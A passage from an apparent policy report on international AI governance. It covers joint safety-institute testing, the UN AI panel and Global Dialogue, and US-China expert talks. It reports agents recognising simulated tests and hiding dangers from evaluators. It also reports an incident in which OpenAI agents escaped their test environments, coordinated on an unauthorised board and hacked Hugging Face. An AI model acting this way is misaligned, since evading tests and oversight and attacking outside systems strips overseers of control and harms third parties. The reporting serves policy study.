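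There were only 156 tasks per language, and the main results came from a single run. For an agent that passes 40% of them, the usual margin of error from sampling alone is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues sensibly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on small differences between languages.

Other difficulties came from the tools:

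- **Unrealistic design.** A simulated search tool did not accept the commands that work on the real website. Agents used the real commands anyway and failed.
- **Inconsistent translation.** Institutes translated about 1,000 tools as well as 1,200 tasks. If they translated a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could break.
- **Recognising the test.** In English, one agent appeared to realise at least twice that its surroundings were simulated, and the other at least five times. One carried out a harmful task while advising responsible use of "such simulations".

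Bengio and colleagues warned that models which recognise a test can hide dangers from testers. A model can also seem more dangerous than it is if it behaves badly only because it treats the test scenario as unreal.

The AI judges also did worse than before. One judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Sometimes an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

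The judges' instructions caused some of the trouble. An early version listed only ways to fail, so the judges sometimes flagged successful outcomes as failures, and Singapore's team had to add ways to pass. French testers noticed that the instructions required the judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. They wrote a version without that step and tried it on another model.

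### What the cybersecurity tests found

Britain's institute led a separate part of the agentic exercise, in which testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks. They agreed on baseline settings, and then each changed one setting at a time to see whether it affected the score.

Most changes made little difference. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions had no significant effect. One model got worse when the testers raised its "temperature", which makes its output more random, and the other did not. The choice of benchmark mattered most, because one set of puzzles was much harder.

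A token is a word or piece of a word, and testers have to limit how many an agent may use because each one costs money. On the harder benchmark, one model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the allowance barely improved its success rate, so the model had apparently been wasting tokens rather than running out too soon.

The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others. Two testers who each tried one of these puzzles once could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model could solve it, without either making an error. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that evaluators in any country would gain too little from ten attempts to justify doubling the work.

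### Who ran the models

Official descriptions of the exercises list the participating governments side by side, which makes their roles look more equal than they were. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. Ten members took part in the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States sat out, so there were 29 records.

They distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests and how it scores the results. An institute can hold part of this, for example by writing tasks that others score under their own rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs.

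| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or added new parts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leads ran the models in every exercise and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's part in the design grew. In the multilingual exercise, its staff annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. For the agentic exercise, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which added risks that matter in the region. Among the other non-lead institutes, only France's contributed new tasks. But Singapore's institute ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them under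 its own framework. The reports do not record Kenya running a model or having any right to repeat the test.

Canada's institute has no documented model runs either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. The institute had good linguists and may have preferred to focus on translation and analysis.

It is reasonable to want one institute to run all the tests, because if ten institutes use ten set-ups, a difference between the Farsi and French results might come from the computers rather than the languages. Japan and Australia reran parts of the multilingual exercise partly to check this. However, the cybersecurity tests show that several institutes can run models within one exercise if they first agree on the settings. Adan and colleagues want future exercises to give each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part. That would be slower, but more governments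 could then test a model on their own.

It might also catch errors sooner. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and the Kenyan staff who could best spot mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over how the judges worked. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of labour caused the errors. AI models tend to be weaker in these languages, so a Kenyan-run judge might have made similar errors.

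The study is limited by its reliance on published documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than other members' work. "Not documented" therefore means only that nobody reported a role, and seven of the ten members have no recorded role in the pilot. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose not to run models or had no opportunity to. The coding reflects the agreed judgement of three researchers, who plan to interview participants. The interviews should help settle how the institutes divided the work.

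Companies don't prevent institutes from testing open-weight models, at least. Kenya's institute could download Gemma 2 now. Adan and colleagues note that it has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years but, according to public records, no computing power of its own. Funding could solve much of this capacity-building problem.

### From San Diego to the first guidance

The San Diego meeting in December 2025 brought the institutes together with researchers and companies alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Members agreed on eight points, which AISI lists as clear objectives, transparent and repeatable methods, settings suited to the test's purpose, quality checks, separate reporting of each evaluation, findings that non-specialists can follow, valid results, and attention to different languages and cultures.

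Few evaluators would dispute these points, but applying them to actual tests is more demanding. Making a test "transparent and repeatable", for example, would require the tester to publish the number of attempts, the token limit and the judge's instructions. The exercises had shown that some of these choices can change a result.

By July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside another machine learning conference, they had completed their first best-practice guidance. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines what it covers:

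- defining what the evaluation is for and choosing benchmarks to match;
- keeping evaluations comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and in how the tester scores them;
- improving "elicitation", the work of getting a model to show what it can really do;
- running the tests, keeping logs and finding bugs.

Elicitation matters because a model may fail a test that it could pass with better instructions or tools. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wants to measure the model's best performance, while one studying everyday use wants to measure its typical performance. If two evaluators don't say which they measured, nobody can compare their results.

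The network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the US standards agency, and adds specific recommendations for third-party evaluators, including on elicitation. This was sensible because American evaluators that already follow NIST's document do not have to replace it, and evaluators elsewhere get advice that should be compatible with American practice. It also gave the United States a stake in the network's work when Washington was wary of other international efforts on AI. But as with the OECD's definition of an AI system, building on an existing text entrenches the choices of whoever wrote it.

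AISI's outline does not include attention to languages and cultures among its four topics, although it was one of the San Diego points and the network had more evidence on it than on any other subject. The full guidance may cover it under another heading. If it doesn't, an evaluator could follow the guidance carefully and still test a model only in English.

The institutes divided up some of the questions left open in San Diego, and three of them published papers. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. Canada's argued for being as open as possible except about details that could help people build weapons or get around safeguards. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision a test will inform, then run a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

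The guidance has passed the drafting and adoption steps described in the first section, but it is not yet clear whether evaluators use it. AISI expects it to make evaluations more comparable but gives no example of an evaluator that has changed its procedures because of it. Only a few months have passed, which is a short time for such a change to show. Even later, it may be hard to prove that the guidance caused a change, because careful evaluators probably already followed the practices it describes. The best evidence would be two reports by the same evaluator, one from before July 2026 and one from after, with the second disclosing attempts, settings and elicitation methods that the first left out.

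### The dispute over unreleased models

The joint exercises tested models that were already public, but finding a dangerous ability is most useful before release, when the company can still delay the model or strengthen its safeguards. Britain's institute does much of its work at that stage, and it depends on AI companies to give it access voluntarily.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged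 that his staff did not have access to it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

The official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies". The security concern is serious because a model that is good at finding software flaws could be used against American networks, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak.

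The request was part of a wider change in American policy: the government had become more interested in testing, but wanted to test models before others did. In May 2026 it had expanded its testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first request of its kind before a launch.

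The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share models with the British institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of that report. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters by then, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Even if the report is right, the reversal only removes an obstacle, because the tests remain voluntary.

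Bloomberg describes Britain's institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In every joint exercise it had led a part and run models, and it had written some of the statistical methods. It seemed to hold both kinds of authority in Adan and colleagues' scheme, but they count infrastructure as an evaluator's own only if a provider cannot withdraw it. By that standard, Britain's position on unreleased models was closer to Kenya's than its budget would suggest, because its staff could design any test but might have no model to run it on.

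The institute was also vulnerable to a decision by a government that was not party to its agreements with the companies. Spending more on computers or researchers would not have protected it. Britain could pass a law requiring companies to submit models before selling them there, but a company could then release its model in Britain later or not at all. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organisations. The EU AI Office's legal powers probably do not cover a model that nobody offers in the EU.

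The request does not seem to have threatened the network, to which both governments belong. This fits the two payoff tables in the first section. Agreeing on how to report the number of attempts is like choosing a reporting format, where each institute gains by matching the others. But a government may prefer to keep early access to a powerful model for itself, at least for a few weeks, even if sharing it would make its allies safer.

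## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Most countries do not belong to the OECD, the G7 or the network of AI safety institutes. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries took part in none of them and that only seven, all developed nations, took part in all, according to *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. No more than seven countries could have taken part in all of them, because one initiative was the G7's own and closed to outsiders. The absence of the other 118 is a better argument for acting through the UN, where they all have a seat.

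The advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue open to every government. It did not recommend an international AI agency, though it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating both the panel and the dialogue. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the direct product of the advisory body's recommendation. The General Assembly took another eleven months to settle the details in resolution 79/325, a four-page text adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

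### Separate jobs for scientists and governments

The panel assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance discusses policy. For example, if governments want to know whether AI companion apps harm teenagers, the panel can review the studies and report how strong the evidence is. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot tell governments to ban the apps for under-16s. At the Dialogue, ministers, companies and children's charities can debate a ban, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can adopt a rule. A government that wanted one would have to propose it to the General Assembly, another organisation or its own parliament.

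The panel must produce one summary report a year and present it at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel can also publish shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

Governments excluded military AI from both the panel and the Dialogue. This separation will be hard to maintain, since a model that can find security flaws in a hospital's network can probably find them in an air force's. Governments also provided no new money, so the Secretary-General has to support both bodies from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily if they do so publicly.

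In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the panel's independence. The developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries fiercely opposed anything that might let governments influence it. Almost everyone wanted to protect it from large technology companies and from the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donors' money.

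The negotiators could not agree on much detail, so they settled for a vague text that does not specify who decides the panel's rules of procedure. At the climate panel (IPCC) and the biodiversity panel (IPBES), a plenary of member states decides such rules, including how to prepare and approve reports. Oweke was on one side of these negotiations, but his account fits the resolution, which has a lot of detail about who may sit on the panel and almost none about how members should settle a disagreement.

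### Forty members and 117 votes

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats (United Nations, 2026). The Secretary-General drew up the list of 40 after an open call. He had to balance expertise, region and gender, choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer, and leave out UN staff. Candidates had to declare any conflicts of interest, but a conflict did not disqualify them. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

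The General Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote. In February 2026 the United States asked for one, and the list passed by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no vote.

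The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created both pass without a vote, although it was willing to stand alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. American opposition therefore seems to have hardened between August and February.

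Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, saying that he helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to treat capacity building as a core issue. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

Britain's request was important because readers who don't know how the UN panel's members settle their disputes can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise between two members who disagreed. Bengio has the last word in the International AI Safety Report, and governments have it in the IPCC's summaries, so a reader who knows this can work out what a cautious sentence in either probably means.

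### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in New York on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Its central finding is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also repeated the safety report's warning that clear evidence may come too late.

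Another theme is who gains from AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a press release (United Nations, 2026) that AI's benefits go to places that already have strong institutions, skills and data. Elsewhere, he said, it can put people out of work and leave communities dependent on systems that others designed without them.

Gill added that the report had "independently verified" these realities, but that claim is too strong. The panel's task is to synthesise existing research, and 40 people with other jobs could not have checked much of that research in four months. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

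In his statement on the report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Science can rarely give such guarantees, so this alone gives a minister little guidance. He also said that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems is growing, which is more informative because researchers can test that claim and measure how often the behaviour occurs.

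The thematic briefs may prove more useful than the annual report. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the panel published a detailed account in September, as the General Assembly opened. That was quick, but Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and a brief on a recent incident must rely heavily on what the company involved chooses to disclose.

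### Two assessments with the same chair

Governments now have two international scientific assessments of AI, and Bengio leads both. He co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Agreement by 30 nations at Bletchley Park, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| **Subject** | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
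| **Choice of experts** | Chair picks the writers | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
| **Experts** | Over 30 writers, plus advisers | 40 members from all five UN regions |
| **Governments' part in the text** | Nominees comment on drafts | No formal part |
| **Policy recommendations** | None | None |
| **Timed for** | AI summits | Global Dialogue |
| **Shorter publications** | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |
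| **United States** | Did not put its name to the 2026 edition | Voted against appointing the members |

The scopes of the safety report and the UN panel mostly complement each other. The safety report narrowed its scope in 2026 partly because the panel would cover broader risks. A labour minister interested in jobs, or an education minister interested in AI in schools, will find more in the panel's work.

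The UN panel and the safety report overlap a good deal on the most advanced systems. Both have warned that safeguards lag behind capabilities, that evidence may come too late and that AI agents can deceive the people testing them. The panel's brief on agents could easily have been one of the safety report's Key Updates. Some repetition is useful, because at least 164 governments have no nominee on the safety report's advisory panel and may trust a body whose members the General Assembly appointed. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the UN panel adds legitimacy to findings that were already fairly credible.

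Having Bengio as a shared chair makes it easier to avoid wasted work, as he can steer a topic to whichever team is better placed to handle it. However, agreement between the two assessments does not amount to two independent confirmations, because if Bengio overestimates a risk, both may overestimate it. Ressa and the other 38 members are a check on this at the UN, though it is hard to say how strong a check without knowing how they make decisions.

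For now, keeping both the UN panel and the safety report looks like a precaution that takes little extra effort. The safety report still has no permanent home, but merging it with the panel might not give it one, because the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in September 2027. A merger would leave governments with a single assessment whose future depended on that decision.

### Fifteen hundred submissions and two days in Geneva

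The Dialogue had its ceremonial launch in New York in September 2025. Its first working session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside two established UN technology events. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Secretary-General's office, the UN's digital technologies office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union shared the secretariat.

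López and Tammsaar consulted for about six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. They praise the co-chairs for asking contributors what the Dialogue could add to existing forums instead of assuming it would add something.

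In the submissions, governments were the only group that put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, IT-Online reported. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. This is weak evidence that the process was useful, because people who choose to write to a forum tend to want it to exist.

The programme, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), left little time for debate. On the first morning, the panel had an hour to present its report, governments had two hours for high-level speeches, and companies, academics and civil society had one hour. The afternoon sessions on AI's opportunities and on the gap between rich and poor countries ran at the same time, so a delegation with only one expert had to choose between them. The other two themes were safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

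The co-chairs reported that more than 3,000 people attended, with national delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. If all the ministers had spoken in the two hours on the first morning, each would have had less than two minutes.

Other accounts give higher numbers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The summary's 163 refers to national delegations, whereas a count of countries can include those represented only by a company or charity. The extra 1,200 people may have registered without attending or come mainly for the other events that week.

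### Four points of convergence

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. Several civil society coalitions had already released Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), with recommendations for the next Dialogue, six weeks earlier. López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

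- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries gain the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it.
- Persistent gaps in computing power, connectivity, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
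- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are the co-chairs' observations, and no government voted on them. Few delegations would have disputed any of the four before the Geneva meeting. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", that is, on what to govern, what to do first and who should do it.

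States' written statements cast doubt on the point about human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, examined them. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, "dignity" or "freedom". Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

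Countries that did not mention human rights in their speeches do not necessarily oppose them. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, so it presumably just chose to speak about other topics in Geneva. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 in the General Assembly that February but raised human rights in its own statement in July, which suggests that the bloc leaves out what its members cannot agree on. Still, if the bloc that includes most UN members could not agree to mention human rights, the co-chairs' "convergence" would probably break down if countries tried to turn it into obligations.

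The scholars also found little in the speeches about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. They thought the most promising theme was universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, because this fits the UN's development work and could produce real commitments. Those commitments would cost money, and the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Both are a reasonable test of whether richer countries meant what they said about closing gaps.

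Aneja and Gupta argue that the UN treats limited access to AI as a deficit to fill, and so avoids asking who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, or whether AI helps development projects at all. For example, a ministry that receives free access to a foreign chatbot may end up dependent on a supplier it cannot audit. This is a good argument for attaching conditions to access, but a weaker one against access itself, since a country with no computing power or trained staff cannot audit anything.

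### Legitimacy and the lack of decisions

Supporters of the Dialogue argue that it offers something no other AI forum can, which Joris de Mooij describes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) as a combination of universality and political legitimacy. Every state takes part on formally equal terms, and civil society, universities and companies are present too. The G7 can write a code of conduct in a few months, but a government that didn't help write it has little reason to feel bound by it. De Mooij concedes that the same inclusiveness makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

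Critics mostly accept that the Dialogue is inclusive but complain that it produces no results. Aneja and Gupta write that the UN lacks the authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments, and that researchers and affected communities had documented most of the harms long before the Geneva meeting. They add that speakers seldom identified the companies and governments responsible. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that are already well understood, and to set out what it expects companies to do about those harms, including mandatory disclosures.

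The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups and academics, helped to organise an event in Geneva where participants were also disappointed. They concluded that multilateral AI governance has created places to talk but has not shown how outsiders' contributions change the outcome. The 1,500 submissions illustrate the problem, because the Dialogue had no draft text for anyone to change. The drafters of the EU's code of practice also received hundreds of comments, but they published successive drafts, so readers could see a provision on discrimination move from one list to another and partly back again.

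In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a roadmap with annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models and a negotiated declaration on AI and the integrity of information. The Geneva meeting produced neither. But the resolution required only a co-chairs' summary from the first Dialogue, and López and Tammsaar delivered one. Critics are right that the Dialogue makes no decisions, but the responsibility lies mainly with the governments that designed it that way in August 2025.

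A universal forum is also better suited to some problems than to others. At the Security Council in September 2026, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting incidents, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for systems to report and classify them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This resembles the reporting-format problem in the first section, so an agreement could last without enforcement powers. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed systems for verifying what states' frontier models can do. Two days of speeches cannot provide the verification needed where a state might gain by cheating.

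Other countries could agree on a definition of an incident without the United States, and American companies that operate abroad might adopt it anyway. But an agreement to restrain frontier models would have very little effect without the country where most of the leading developers are based. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue. They think the Dialogue can still be valuable to countries that other forums ignore, but that it cannot indefinitely work around a state whose policies shape everyone else's.

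### The September call for an international institution

The summer's incidents had made AI a central subject by the time world leaders gathered in New York in September 2026. It came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five in 2022.

On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The list of countries begins with Norway and Finland and includes Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day the list had 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

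The statement's signatories asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", a more cautious request than the demand for a UN watchdog that press coverage suggested. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. It could be a UN agency, but the signatories did not say it should be. They also did not say what the thresholds are, who would measure them or what states would do after meeting.

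The statement makes firmer requests of others. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" with enough access for independent evaluators. This request is odd because only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to do so. The statement also calls on governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission already work together on evaluation in the institutes' network, so they know how much effort it takes.

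The first 20 signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Only a few of the signatories have companies that train their own large models, so most would give up little by accepting the institution they described. The list is more impressive as a sign of demand, since it covers five continents and includes countries that usually put access to AI ahead of safety. The drafters evidently had those countries in mind when they wrote that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

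Some governments went further on their own. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". António Guterres, the Secretary-General, wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

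In his General Assembly speech on 22 September, President Trump flatly rejected the idea of controlling AI through what he called a "globalist scheme" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He said the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", while watching it closely. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

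Kratsios objected to governance by international bodies but accepted that dialogue would take place. In the same week, the United States and China reached a narrow arrangement on AI incidents, so Washington seems to object more to large institutions than to all cooperation. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), although it is also building its own AI organisation.

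The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, and this was its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. But the meeting was a briefing, and the United States and China can each veto any resolution. An institution with real powers would therefore have to begin as a treaty among willing states, which would have to decide whether it was worth having without the United States.

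### What the second Dialogue must deliver

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed on 16 October 2026, are the UN ambassadors of South Korea, which has a national AI industry and an AI safety institute, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with about 50,000 people. They have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, who only had to describe what they had heard in Geneva. Under the 2025 resolution, the new co-chairs must hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

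The resolution does not specify how long the text should be, what counts as a priority area or whether every government must consent. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the United States can block the text or demand that they remove its substance. If they go ahead without the United States, as the General Assembly did when it appointed the panel, they can probably get a more specific text, but without the support of the most important country. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests using the panel's findings to guide the consultations. This could help with questions of fact, such as how often AI agents escape their testers' control, but it will not help much in deciding who should pay for computing power in poorer countries.

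Protecting children is probably the easiest subject to agree on, but a shared definition of an AI incident would be more useful. Child protection was a prominent theme in Geneva, and no delegation wants to be seen opposing it. The signatories of the September statement, the panel's co-chair and the head of OpenAI have all asked for some form of shared incident reporting, and governments could use a definition in their own laws without waiting for a new institution.

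The agreed text will go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments may decide there whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel in their present form, even though the panel members' terms run until February 2029. A text that only repeated the four points from Geneva would satisfy the resolution, but the Dialogue's supporters would have little to show at the review for two years of meetings.

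## Cooperation between Chinese and Western experts and governments

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN panel figures that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues cite in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A rule for the most capable models would therefore achieve little unless both countries accepted it. Their governments had almost no direct contact on AI safety between 2024 and 2026, and for most of that time scientists and former officials kept talking instead.

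### How a track-two dialogue works

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts from different countries "track two". Usually a research centre in each country invites academics, retired officials and sometimes company researchers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue on AI and national security for seven years (Brookings, *The Beijing Brief*, 2026). The hosts and private foundations generally pay, because participants would find it harder to claim independence if their governments paid for their travel.

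Participants speak for themselves so that they can try out ideas without committing their governments. Suppose a Chinese professor suggests that the two countries should warn each other when an AI agent escapes its developer's control. If the Americans dislike the idea, her government has lost nothing, because it never proposed it. If they like it, she can tell an official she knows, who can pursue it or drop it. A diplomat would need clearance to make the same suggestion, and the other side would treat it as an offer. The drawback is that the Americans cannot tell whether anyone in the Chinese government supports the professor's idea.

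A statement from such a meeting can reach officials through the press, but private briefings probably matter more. Some participants also advise their governments. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government and has signed statements from dialogues with Western scientists. Briefings leave no public record, so claims about the influence of track-two talks are hard to check. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the Tsinghua talks with exploring issues before governments had fully developed their positions. This is plausible, but it does not show that the governments learned anything from the talks.

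### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum runs. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. As of March 2026, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* listed four meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

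The statements became more specific. In Oxford the scientists asked governments to register powerful models and require outside audits. In Beijing they proposed five red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its behaviour.

The Venice statement, published as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, explained how countries might enforce such limits. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own government that a system will not cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate the national authorities and could later set standards, with market access depending on compliance. This was meant to change the payoffs described in the first section, since a country that cheated would lose customers. The Shanghai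 statement mostly repeated these requests more urgently, because researchers had by then caught models deceiving people in experiments.

Governments have since done several things that resemble what the scientists asked for.

| Request | Later government action | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Register powerful models (Oxford, 2023) | The EU's AI Act makes developers notify the Commission of the most capable models | Weak: the EU was already negotiating the Act |
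| Agree on red lines (Beijing, March 2024) | In Seoul that May, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks | Timing only, and China did not sign |
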